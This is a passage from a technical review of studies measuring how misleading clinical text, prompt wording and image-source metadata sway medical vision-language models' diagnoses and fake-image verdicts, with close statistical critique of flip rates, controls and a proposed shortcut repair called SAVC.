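$$\frac{0.83 - 0.17}{0.83} = \frac{0.66}{0.83} \approx 0.80$$

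The group reports a rate of 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro. That value is impossible under the formula printed in the follow-up but is consistent with the old formula, so the group appears to have changed the definition and kept the earlier calculation. Gemini 3 Pro's true rate is about 0.8, and GPT-5's is at least 0.78. Comparisons with other models need the corrected figures, because the reported one makes Gemini 3 Pro look considerably more resistant than it was.

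If 0.660 is a share of all cases, it equals the whole fall in accuracy, so almost no cases changed from wrong to right. If the model followed the text and its baseline errors were spread evenly across normal and abnormal cases, about 69% of cases would have changed from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. The reported figure fits better if nearly all the baseline errors fell in one class.

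The model may have missed abnormal cases whose text did not reveal the finding, or it may have called "No Finding" cases abnormal because the label was wrong. When a radiologist checked 687 reports for Johnson and colleagues, only 38% of the programs' "No Finding" labels were correct. That sample was deliberately rich in disease, so the labels should be much more accurate for ordinary cases, but "No Finding" makes up half of the follow-up's test set. Reporting accuracy separately for normal and abnormal films would show which explanation is correct.

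### Adding old reports that contradict the film

A second experiment in the follow-up kept the current text and added earlier reports. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five reports dated 3 to 12 months before the current film: an MRI of the brain, a CT of the abdomen and pelvis, an ultrasound of the wrist, an X-ray of the knee and a chest X-ray. The group put zero to five of these before the current image and text. Performance got worse with the added history, which the group interprets as a failure to filter out irrelevant information.

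The word "irrelevant" doesn't fit the design well. The group had GPT-5 write every added report to contradict the current film, so an abnormal film came with only normal old reports, and vice versa. A model given five such reports has five texts pointing to the wrong answer and one pointing to the right one. The earlier chest X-ray is also relevant, because radiologists compare a new film with the previous one whenever they can, though a clear chest six months ago doesn't rule out an effusion today.

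The experiment shows that contradictory history can make a model miss an answer it would otherwise get right, even with the current text still present. To show that irrelevant history can do the same, the group would need to leave out the chest report and make half of the wrist and knee reports agree with the film. If accuracy fell equally with agreeing and contradicting reports, the cause would be the amount of text. If it fell only with contradicting reports, the model would be applying a wrist finding to a chest, which is a much stranger error and more worrying in a system that reads whole patient records.

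### Changing only the wording of the question

The follow-up's last experiment kept the image and the clinical text and changed the prompt. The group asked for the same yes/no judgement in four formats: a plain question, a role-play in which the model assists a clinician, a formal consultation request and a checklist. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all four formats always get the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Changing the format sometimes changed the answer on the same case, including from correct to wrong. The role-play prompt seems to be the same one that included an instruction to prioritise the image, so the four formats may not have been quite equivalent.

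*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer, using 26,850 chest X-ray questions and 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and a second model kept only those that would have the same answer as the original question for any X-ray. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the share of paraphrases that reversed a model's answer ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, an older medical model. Synonyms reversed answers least often, in 6% to 8% of cases. Slight changes in the phrasing used to ask about a finding, such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?", reversed 25% to 35%.

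A model can also be consistent because it makes little use of the film. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B's flip rate under rewording was about half that of the smaller MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the film with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time and the smaller one 66.4%. They see a trade-off between stable answers and use of the image. However, they compared only three models, and the third doesn't fit that pattern. CheXagent had the highest flip rate, 28.1%, yet kept 71.2% of its answers without the film, more than MedGemma-4B did. It is safer to conclude that a low flip rate under rewording is a poor guide to whether a model uses the image.

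Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to wording. PSF-Med (2026), the benchmark's results page, added figures for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in August 2026. Across 24,336 pairs of original and reworded questions, the three models combined changed their answer 8.4% of the time. The questions were the 500 hardest from each of three collections, so the rate on ordinary questions should be lower.

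Some of those flips come from ordinary variation between runs. The page includes one repeat run with an identical prompt, for the smaller GPT-5 mini on the MIMIC-CXR questions. The model changed 7.5% of its answers in that run, compared with 11.2% when the question was reworded, so about two thirds of its apparent sensitivity to wording could be this variation. The three newer models have no such repeat, so their 8.4% is best treated as an upper limit on how often rewording changes their answers to these questions. These rates are far too low to account for the 65-point fall that followed a swapped report.

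## Rewriting one finding in the indication, prior report or draft note

The *MC-CXR* benchmark from Lee and colleagues changes much less of the text than a whole-report swap does. A radiologist rewrites one finding in a text that accompanies the film, and the models also receive the same film with a reliable text of the same kind.

The benchmark edits the indication, the report on the patient's previous film, and a draft note (a preliminary reading of the current film). Working systems already receive such texts. The report generator prompt printed in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes the indication, the prior report, and an instruction to compare the two films. An outdated report or a mistaken draft would therefore go straight into the model's input.

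### How the radiologist makes the pairs

Each case has a true finding, X, and a plausible but false alternative, Y, which the radiologist chose in advance. The radiologist rewrites each of the case's texts to imply Y instead of X and keeps everything else the same, including location, side, severity, wording about time and any findings the text rules out. In the invented example below, X is pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and Y is pneumonia.

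| Version | Indication |
|---|---|
| Original | 72-year-old man with heart failure and swollen ankles. Two days of moderate breathlessness, crackles at both bases, no chest pain. Edema? |
| Rewritten | 72-year-old man with fever and productive cough. Two days of moderate breathlessness, crackles at both bases, no chest pain. Pneumonia? |

For the reliable versions, Lee and colleagues used the original indication, the patient's real prior report and a draft note that the radiologist prepared from the current report. They also made two visual pairs. One compares the patient's own previous film with a film from another patient who has Y, and the other compares an arrow on the finding with an arrow pointing elsewhere. The image alone, the six texts and the two older films each cover all 240 cases, while the two arrow versions cover 163 and 199, for a total of 2,522 test instances (9 × 240 + 163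 + 199).

Lee and colleagues tested ten models: seven small open models, two of them medical, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They queried the last three in May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

### Misleading text beside reliable text

The table averages results over the ten models. The flip rates use the image alone as the baseline input. The accuracy columns cover all 240 cases, including those a model got wrong at baseline. Average accuracy from the image alone was 24%.

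| Text | Harmful flips, misleading | Harmful flips, reliable | Net flip rate (points) | Accuracy, misleading | Accuracy, reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 45.6% | 31.3% | 14.3 | 18% | 30% |
| Prior report | 60.9% | 28.1% | 32.8 | 13% | 33% |
| Draft note | 78.1% | 13.3% | 64.8 | 9% | 66% |

Most of the new wrong answers were the ones the text implied. Across all ten models, the misleading texts produced 956 harmful flips, and 713 of these (74.6%) were to Y, compared with the 9% expected if errors were spread evenly. Average directional agreement was 85.3% for draft notes and about 64% for both indications and prior reports. The published totals imply that misleading draft notes changed 368 of the models' 570 correct answers (65%) to the false finding in the note.

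A careful human reader might be swayed in the same order, because an indication only raises a suspicion, a prior report describes an older film, and a draft note is supposed to describe the current one. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the texts' authority and assertiveness separately, so the results can't show which property makes the draft note so effective.

Misleading indications only slightly lowered the commercial models' overall accuracy. GPT-5.5 fell from 30.4% to 27.9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 28.3% to 25.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 21.2% to 20.4%. For Claude, nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Since a misleading indication gives no reason to switch to the right answer, much of the change in both directions is probably instability, or a reaction to having any text at all. Misleading draft notes lowered accuracy far more, to between 10% and 12% for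 all three models.

### What the reliable texts control for

Each misleading text resembles the reliable version in length, style and most of its content, so comparing the two controls for much of the effect of adding any text to an image. However, the reliable texts are still inadequate as control edits.

The reliable draft note leaks the label because it comes from the report on the current film, which explains why average accuracy rises to 66%. The net flip rate of 64.8 points therefore compares a note with the right answer to one with a wrong answer. A model that ignored the film and copied the note would have a net flip rate of 100 points.

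Also testing the model without the text shows how much of such a difference is harm. *When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) gave a small eye-image model retinal photographs with the lesion outlined and asked it to choose between hemorrhage and drusen (yellow deposits under the retina). The model was right 75% of the time with no added statement, 85% when a sentence named the right finding and 46% when the same sentence named the wrong one. Of the 39-point difference between the two sentences, 10 points are help from the true one and 29 are harm from the false one. In *MC-CXR*, the draft notes helped more than they harmed. Over all 240 cases, the reliable note raised average accuracy by about 42 points and the misleading one lowered it by about 14, mainly because the models gave few correct answers without a note.

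The reliable indications and prior reports are genuine documents, apart from two indications that the radiologist had to reconstruct, but nobody checked that they imply X. A prior report may accurately describe a finding that has since cleared. A true history can also mislead. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, a study of bone tumours, the AI systems almost always put a fracture or another injury first in four tumour cases with a history of trauma. One patient, a 15-year-old with bone cancer, had a mass nearly 13 cm long on his MRI scan. The tumour had also caused a fracture, so the systems followed accurate information and missed the main diagnosis.

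Some of the flips under reliable indications and prior reports may therefore occur because the model follows the reliable text, which would make the net rates for those two sources too low. The leaked answer makes the net rate for draft notes too high. From indications to draft notes, the net rate rises by 50.5 points, but the flip rate under misleading text rises by 32.5. The other 18 points come from differences between the reliable texts.

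Average accuracy rose from 24% to 30% when the models received reliable indications, so despite the 31.3% flip rate, the indications corrected more answers than they made wrong.

### Correct answers that were luck

The models' accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. Guessing evenly among twelve options gives 8.3%, so some of the "correct" baseline answers must be luck. Suppose a model either recognises the finding or guesses evenly. For every eleven wrong guesses there should then be about one lucky one, and with $|C|$ correct answers out of 240, the expected number of lucky ones is

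$$L \approx \frac{240 - |C|}{11}$$

Llama-3.2-11B answered 20 cases correctly and 220 wrongly, so luck could account for all 20 correct answers. Luck would account for about 15 of GPT-5.5's 73 correct answers and 14 of the 86 from NV-Reason-CXR-3B, the best model. Across all ten models, it would account for about 166 of 570 correct answers, or 29%.

A model that answers correctly by luck is easily moved to another answer because it only weakly favours the first. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured a similar effect in eleven frontier models with text-only moral questions. For each conversation in which the user objected, they ran a control with only the objection deleted. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own answers to the question were closely divided than when they were always the same. If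 the conversation contained an answer that the model rarely gave, the model tended to return to its usual answer almost regardless of what the user said, and a flip rate would count that change as deference.

Repeating the baseline question can filter out some answers that were correct by chance. When Ahmed and colleagues asked each question six times, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer every time on only about half of them. Its one significant effect disappeared once they kept only the questions it always got right.

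Repetition can't reveal a model that always makes the same guess. If a model answers "Pneumonia" whenever it is unsure, it will be right all six times on every pneumonia film. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected from how often the model gives each answer, so 0 again means no better than chance. Lee and colleagues report 0.001 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.008 for Llama. These two models' answers were almost unrelated to the film, so there was little image reading for the text to override. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.230, and the highest was 0.282.

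Luck can't explain the whole result for GPT-5.5. When Lee and colleagues reran two of the misleading texts on its 73 correct cases, the draft note flipped 56 and the prior report flipped 40. Even if all 15 or so lucky answers flipped, the draft note would still have flipped 41 of the other 58 (71%) and the prior report 25 (43%).

A few of the reference answers are also in doubt. The second radiologist, who checked 51 cases without seeing any model's output, confirmed X in 43, was unsure in 6 and had concerns about 2. All 51 draft notes were free of unintended findings, compared with 44 indications and 37 prior reports. Some of the wrong answers under misleading prior reports may therefore follow an unintended third finding in the report. The published counts don't show whether the draft notes implied Y, though the models' 85% directional agreement suggests they did.

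### Text against arrows and older films

Misleading visual cues also flipped many answers, but only 78 of the 443 harmful flips (17.6%) were to Y. The other patient's film flipped 35.7% of correct answers, compared with 29.2% for the patient's own previous film. Arrows pointing away from the finding flipped 61.7%, compared with 42.4% for arrows pointing at it, though the two arrow conditions cover different sets of cases.

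The difference in directional agreement between text and visual cues is 57.0 points (95% interval 50.9 to 62.8), and it appears in all ten models. It falls to 47.7 points without the draft notes, and is 55.9 points among models with at least 20% accuracy from the image alone.

This result doesn't establish that the models rely more on text than on visual evidence of equal strength. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether Y was recognisable from the visual cues alone. An arrow marks a place without naming a disease. The other patient's film does show Y, but the models identified the finding on a film only 24% of the time on average. Even a model that relied entirely on this older film would probably name Y in only about a quarter of cases, so directional agreement of 18.0% for these films isn't surprisingly low. A fair comparison would need text and visual cues that convey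 Y about equally well on their own.

### One letter from one run

The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not abstain or report two findings. A radiologist who saw edema on the film and "pneumonia" in the draft could mention both. The commercial models also ran with minimal reasoning. Some of the answer options overlap, since pneumonia can appear on a film as a lung opacity. A change from "Pneumonia" to "Lung Opacity" still counts as a harmful flip. This overlap should affect reliable and misleading texts alike, so the net rate removes part of the problem.

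Each result comes from one run, which can miss or exaggerate changes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a language model that became more likely to give in to a user while its most probable answer stayed the same. Repeated sampling showed this effect, but a run that always took the most probable answer did not.

When Park and Park prompted the eye-image model to describe the lesions step by step before answering, its accuracy with the false sentence fell from 46% to 36%. That model has only one billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about whether more reasoning would help the commercial models detect the conflict.

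### Telling the model to prefer the image

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a different system instruction would protect GPT-5.5. Changing only the instruction, they reran the 73 cases that the model had originally answered correctly from the image. The image-first instruction named the current film as the primary evidence. The conflict-aware instruction told the model to prefer the film when other information disagreed with it.

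| Instruction | Harmful flips, misleading prior report | Harmful flips, misleading draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 73 (54.8%) | 56 of 73 (76.7%) |
| Image-first | 42 of 73 (57.5%) | 55 of 73 (75.3%) |
| Conflict-aware | 27 of 73 (37.0%) | 30 of 73 (41.1%) |

The image-first instruction made no clear difference. The conflict-aware instruction lowered the flip rate by 17.8 points for prior reports (95% interval 8.2 to 28.8) and by 35.6 points for draft notes (24.7 to 46.6). With the misleading draft note still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 26 more cases than under the original instruction, so it had often followed the note when it could still get the answer from the film.

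Weaker models may have no such answer to recover. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) showed four open models chest films with mismatched reports and asked whether the film supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None of the models answered "contradicted". When one model could no longer answer "inconclusive", it reported a contradiction for at most 3.0% of mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3% of matched ones. They argue that harder prompting can't recover a judgement the model hasn't made. But they didn't first check whether the models could detect the findings, and 61% to 79% of one model's answers were invalid. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that their conclusion doesn't extend to models that read films better.

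The conflict-aware instruction may not work on other models either. Ahmed and colleagues stated in the system prompt that all documents in the conversation were synthetic. When a scripted user cited radiologists who disagreed with the model, the statement lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate from 77.8% to 47.3% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 91.1% to 98.1%.

The pilot also left out the reliable texts, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 had become better at resolving conflicts or had started to discount all text. Training can have the second effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often on one fact-checking dataset, but it was also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real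 evidence.

The accuracy figures show how costly it could be to discount all text. GPT-5.5 scored 70.8% with the reliable draft note, 10.8% with the misleading one and 30.4% with the image alone. If a share $q$ of draft notes is misleading, ignoring the notes is better only when

$$0.304 > 0.708(1-q) + 0.108q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.67$$

On these films, GPT-5.5 would do better without the notes only if more than two thirds of the notes were wrong. An instruction that reduced harmful flips by making the model ignore every note could therefore lower its accuracy in ordinary use. Rerunning the test with reliable notes under the conflict-aware instruction would show whether that happens.

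Newer systems still struggle to correct a faulty draft, even when told directly to look for errors. In *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents received a draft of the findings with planted errors, such as a change to a finding's presence, location or severity. The instructions attributed the draft to a junior radiologist and told the agents to correct it. The agents could zoom in on the film and consult any earlier studies. GPT-6 Astra produced a report with no significant errors in 6 of 10 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 5, and the six agents together succeeded in 29 of 60 attempts. Liu and colleagues didn't test the agents on the same films without a draft, so the failures may be due to poor reading of the film as much as trust in the text.

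## Changing one metadata field: the source of the image

Even a careful rewrite of one finding changes several words, and some rewritten prior reports in *MC-CXR* accidentally implied a third finding. A researcher can make a smaller edit by changing a single metadata field. Chiu and colleagues change only the field that gives the source of the image. They also ask whether a medical image is real or AI-edited, rather than which disease it shows. An insurer might need to know this because a forged image can support a false claim, and wrongly flagging a real one can delay a patient's treatment.

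The study tested 17 models: five medical VLMs, five general open models, five commercial models (including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced) and two models built to detect fake images. Each model judged every image under five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Image alone | The image |
| Base metadata | The image, basic demographic fields and the diagnosis |
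| Hospital | The same, plus "Source: Hospital" |
| AI-preprocessed | The same, plus "Source: AI-preprocessed" |
| AI-edited | The same, plus "Source: Edited by Nano Banana (AI Editing Technique)" |

Nano Banana is the nickname of a Google image-editing model. Most comparisons use the image with its base metadata as the baseline. The hospital label suggests that the image is real, and the AI-edited label suggests that it is fake. The "AI-preprocessed" label is ambiguous, because removing noise from a scan with software does not make it a forgery. Chiu and colleagues describe the AI-edited label as an upper-bound stress test.

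### How the fakes were made and checked

The real images were 1,000 from public collections (500 chest X-rays from NIH ChestX-ray14 and 500 skin-lesion images from ISIC 2019) and 200 children's chest X-rays from a private collection. A model is less likely to have seen the private images in training.

To make an edited version of each real image, Chiu and colleagues first picked a new diagnosis at random, choosing common diagnoses more often than rare ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the editing instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) edited the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the new diagnosis was visible, the anatomy plausible and the image realistic. If an edit failed, the pipeline revised the instructions and tried again, for up to five rounds. Finally, one clinician reviewed the chest X-rays and another reviewed the skin images.

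The fake's record lists the new diagnosis, so it agrees with the edited image, and the base metadata contains no obvious clue that the image is fake. This metadata may make a fake more convincing, because the prompt asks the model to look for contradictions between image and record. On the skin images, InternVL-3.5-8B caught 32.4% of fakes from the image alone but only 10.0% with the base metadata. The 14B version's detection rate fell from 9.6% to 0.6%.

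The checks also made the fakes hard to detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the 17 models under test, and the benchmark contains only fakes that it had already accepted as realistic. This selection partly explains any difficulty it has detecting them. The clinicians judged whether each edit was plausible but did not try to pick out fakes from a mixture of real and edited images, so there is no human score for how visible the editing is.

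Detection from the image alone is also poor outside medicine. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six multimodal models identified an average of only 50.4% of the faces generated by Gemini 3 as fake.

### The effect of the source field

The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, averaged over the 17 models.

| Source field | Real images | Fake images |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Little change | Near zero for the two public datasets, slightly lower for the children's X-rays |
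| AI-preprocessed | Lower, with an interval that excludes zero for the NIH X-rays | Higher, with intervals that exclude zero in all three datasets |
| AI-edited | 55.7 to 66.1 points lower | 59.4 to 63.6 points higher |

The last row gives ranges across the three datasets. The 95% intervals for the AI-edited label are wide because the models differ so much, but they lie entirely below zero for real images and well above zero for fakes. Chiu and colleagues computed these intervals by repeatedly resampling the 17 models and then the images within each model. This accounts for variation between models and between images, but several models belong to the same family and are probably not independent.

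MedGemma-27B correctly accepted 97.6% of the real NIH X-rays with the base metadata, but 0.0% with the AI-edited label. MedGemma-4B fell from 100.0% to 7.6%, and the Gemini models fell nearly to zero. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to the label. Qwen3-VL-32B's acceptance rate fell sharply on all three datasets, while the 8B version's fell much less. FakeVLM, one of the two specialist detectors, was comparatively resistant, though both specialists did poorly on medical images overall.

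For comparison, *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 VLMs a round of persuasive false argument about questions they had answered correctly, and their performance fell by 48.2% on average. In the source-field audit, a label of a few words lowered accuracy on real images by an average of 61.1 points.

A model that answers "real" to everything scores 100% on real images and 0% on fakes, and many of these models came close to this. High baseline accuracy on real images therefore does not show that a model recognised them as real. The label may often have overridden a default answer rather than a judgement based on the image.

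### Why catching more fakes is not better vision

With the AI-edited label, the models caught many more fakes. They also called many more real images fake, by nearly the same amount. Since each dataset has equal numbers of real and fake images, the change in overall accuracy is half the sum of the two changes:

$$\Delta \text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} + \Delta \text{Acc}_{\text{fake}}\right)$$

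Based on the published ranges, this is between about −3 and +4 points in every dataset. The models labeled images "fake" much more often but became hardly any better at distinguishing fake images from real ones.

A shift in the model's decision threshold would produce this result. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured such shifts by adding unrelated sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, to yes/no questions about everyday images. For each question they computed the margin $m$, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the added text was close to a linear function of the margin without it:

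$$m_{\text{text}} \approx a\,m_{\text{no text}} + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. A "yes" therefore flips to "no" unless the original margin exceeded $1.05/0.55 \approx 1.9$, which corresponds to a probability of about 87% for "yes" before the text was added.

Because $a$ is positive, the images keep their order, from most to least likely to deserve a "yes", and only the cut-off moves. If the AI-edited label acts the same way on the margin between "fake" and "real", it will raise both correct detections and false alarms without improving the model's ability to tell fake images from real ones. Chiu and colleagues recorded verdicts, not probabilities, so their data can't confirm this mechanism, but it fits the two nearly equal shifts.

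A simpler experiment shows how much a label can raise accuracy by supplying the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the colour of a polygon in 100 images. It answered 50 correctly with no cue, 91 when marks on the image pointed to the right option and 4 when they pointed to a wrong one, although the polygon was equally visible each time.

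### How half the detections can flip while the average stays still

The hospital label barely changed average accuracy on fakes, yet its harmful flip rate there was between 45.9% and 74.7%. The two numbers have different denominators. Let $t$ be the share of fakes that the model catches at baseline, $h$ the share of those catches that it loses with the label, and $g$ the share of missed fakes that it now catches. Then

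$$\Delta \text{Acc}_{\text{fake}} = g(1-t) - h\,t$$

Suppose a model catches 20 of 500 fakes at baseline. With the hospital label, it misses 12 of those 20 but now catches 10 of the other 480. The harmful flip rate is 60%, but accuracy falls only from 4.0% to 3.6%.

Chiu and colleagues point out that a handful of changes can produce a large percentage here, but they still treat the flips as a concrete case of text changing the verdict. With so few catches, ordinary variation between runs could produce most of the flips. If a model labels a random 4% of images "fake", a second run without any edit would lose, on average, 96% of the earlier catches. Chiu and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, which often include some randomness, and did not rerun the unchanged input to measure it. An interval that excludes zero does not rule this out, because a harmful flip rate cannot be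 negative and a single flip makes it positive.

The AI-related labels raised average detection of fakes but also flipped some correct "fake" verdicts to "real", the opposite of what the labels suggest. Variation between runs is a more natural explanation for those flips than the labels are.

None of this weakens the main result on real images. MedGemma-27B was right on nearly all of the NIH X-rays at baseline and lost all 488 of those correct answers after the edit, so luck and instability can explain very little of the drop.

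### Two verdicts from one response

To test whether the label changes what a model reports seeing or only its final decision, Chiu and colleagues had each model complete a checklist before deciding. The checklist covered texture, noise, edges, anatomical plausibility and colour, followed by the search for contradictions. The model then gave a final answer based on all the inputs, and after that a visual verdict based on the image alone.

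They computed two rates from the cases in which the final answer had flipped from right to wrong. They used the AI-edited label for real images and the hospital label for fakes, which push towards the wrong answer. The verdict split rate is the share of flips in which the final answer and the visual verdict disagree. Because there are only two possible answers, the visual verdict is still correct in these cases. The reasoning rewrite rate is the share of flips in which at least one of the five visual checklist items changed polarity when the label appeared, for example from supporting "real" to supporting "fake".

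On real images, the medical VLMs tended to have lower split rates, with the visual verdict and the final answer usually going wrong together. General and commercial models more often changed the final answer but kept the visual verdict. Within a model family, larger versions often had more splits and fewer rewrites. Chiu and colleagues interpret this as larger models keeping their image-based reasoning stable while the label sways the overall decision. On fake images, splits were rarer and the commercial models often had higher rewrite rates, but there were few flips to analyse.

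The model writes its visual verdict after seeing the label, so the verdict is not an independent reading of the image. Chiu and colleagues argue that this makes the split rate conservative, because if the label also influences the visual verdict, the two verdicts agree more often and the rate understates the true divergence. This argument holds if the visual verdict would otherwise reflect the image. But a model that calls almost everything real could give "real" as its visual verdict by default, which would produce a split without any stable visual reasoning. Asking for two verdicts could also prompt the model to give different ones.

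The order of the response also matters, because the model writes its visual verdict after its final answer, and its earlier words can affect later ones. Bhowal and colleagues edited one clinical detail in a model's reasoning and returned the text to the model in two ways. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 33.3% of eligible cases when the text appeared as outside evidence, but in 73.5% when it appeared as reasoning the model had just written. The figures for MedGemma were 55.9% and 61.6%. Two matching verdicts could therefore mean that the label changed the visual judgement, or that the model stayed consistent with the final answer it had just given.

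The rewrite rate has a different weakness, because a case counts as rewritten if even one of its five items changes. If each item had an independent 5% chance of changing on a rerun, at least one would change in $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of cases without any edit to the text. Comparing these rates with the rate from rerunning the baseline input would show how much of the rewriting is due to the label.

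Mentioning a cue also doesn't stop a model from following it. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a misleading sentence to 50 images that already had misleading marks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned at least one of the cues in 43 explanations, up from 7, but it also chose the wrong answer the cues suggested in 49 cases, up from 44. A response that contradicts itself might help a person who reads all of it and notices the disagreement, but a system that uses only the final answer would still get the wrong one.

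The image-only condition is the only one of the five in which the record cannot influence the model's verdict. Comparing that verdict with the visual verdict for each image would show how often the model's stated visual judgement differs from its judgement without the record.

### Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment

Chiu and colleagues propose a repair that works without retraining the model. They call it Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment (SAVC), and it has four steps.

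1. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini in the experiments, reads only the metadata and flags any field that could settle the real-or-fake question by itself. It needs no list of suspect fields in advance.
2. The system queries the VLM with the original record and again with each flagged value replaced by "Unknown". If the verdict changes, the system treats the field as a confirmed shortcut.
3. The VLM judges the image without any metadata and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.
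4. A fixed rule chooses the final verdict. The system uses the image-only verdict if it found no confirmed shortcut or if visual confidence is high. Otherwise it uses the verdict from the record with "Unknown".

The repair never returns the verdict based on the original record. That verdict serves only to test whether the field matters.

Chiu and colleagues tested the repair on affected cases, which the model got right with the base metadata and wrong with the source label, so accuracy on them starts at 0%. The table compares SAVC with its own image-only step and with a prompt to ignore the source field.

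| Model and label | Dataset | Cases | Told to ignore the field | Image-only step | SAVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | NIH X-rays | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| | Skin images | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| | Children's X-rays | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | NIH X-rays | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| | Skin images | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
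| | Children's X-rays | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The instruction to ignore the field mostly failed, whereas removing the field mostly worked. But SAVC's near-perfect scores are much less informative than they look. At baseline, MedGemma-27B accepted 488 of the 500 real NIH X-rays (97.6%), and it accepted none with the label. Those 488 images are all of the affected cases in the first row, so the row contains no fakes. A program that always answered "real" would have scored 100% on it, higher than SAVC. The counts for the skin images (500 of 500) and the children's X-rays (198 of 200) suggest that those rows are also almost entirely real images.

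The gain over the image-only step is also close to guaranteed. It comes from cases in which the system confirmed a shortcut but visual confidence was not high, so it used the verdict the model gave when "Unknown" replaced the original label. In an affected case, the verdict with the original label is wrong, and since there are only two possible verdicts, a changed verdict must be right. Using the "Unknown" verdict therefore cannot cause a mistake on affected cases, as long as the model repeats its wrong verdict when the system queries it again.

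Testing only affected cases doesn't show how often the repair would make correct verdicts wrong. It would probably do the most harm on fakes with a truthful label. A model that answers "fake" because the record names the editing tool is correct, but SAVC would replace that verdict with one made without the label. Since most of the models rarely catch these fakes from the image or the base metadata, the repair would probably lose most of the roughly 60-point gain. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that SAVC removes confirmed shortcuts even when they give the right answer. A full test would run SAVC on all the real and fake images, with true and false labels, and report both kinds of error. It would also test the simpler alternative of always replacing the source with "Unknown".

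### Whether "Unknown" is neutral

Replacing the value with "Unknown" keeps the record's layout intact, but the record still differs from the baseline, which has no source field. Someone checking for forgeries might also find an unknown source suspicious.

For MedGemma-27B, replacing "Edited by Nano Banana" with "Unknown" changed the verdict in 94.1% to 99.6% of affected cases. The field's value, rather than its presence, must have caused nearly all of those errors. For Lingshu-7B, replacing "AI-preprocessed" with "Unknown" changed the verdict in only 18.2% to 19.8% of affected cases. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the subtler label's less consistent effect. But the cases were selected so that Lingshu-7B had been right in all of them when the record had no source field. Either many of the original flips disappeared on a second run, or "Unknown" left the model just as wrong as "AI-preprocessed"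 did.

When the prompt told Lingshu-7B to ignore the field, the model was still wrong in about 85% to 89% of affected cases on the NIH X-rays and skin images. Most of these flips therefore seem fairly stable, which makes it more likely that the presence of a source field, whatever its value, was enough to change the answer. On the children's X-rays, the model was still wrong in about half of affected cases, so instability may explain more of the flips there.

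Adding uninformative text can change a model's answers. On one benchmark in the study by Wang and colleagues, an unrelated sentence changed 20.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B changed only 4.3% of its answers, but 42.0% when a caption introduced the sentence as "possibly related to the image". Testing all 17 models with "Source: Unknown" as a sixth condition would separate the effect of including the field from the effect of its value.

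### A source label is evidence

The main objection to the audit is that a model should consider an image's source when deciding whether the image is authentic. The prompt calls for a final answer based on all the available evidence, and a record naming an AI editing tool is direct evidence of editing. The label is also true for the fakes, since Nano Banana did edit them.

Records of an image's source exist outside experiments. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) describes a tool that checks images for SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies images made or edited with Google's AI. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* reports that Google made its visible watermarks optional in August 2026 but kept SynthID and the C2PA metadata, which records an image's origin in the file. A typed source field is easier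 to falsify than a watermark, but few people would have a reason to mark a real X-ray as AI-edited.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the images submitted to an insurer are fake, and that an AI-edited label appears on half of the fakes and on one in a thousand real images. The probability that a labelled image is fake is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

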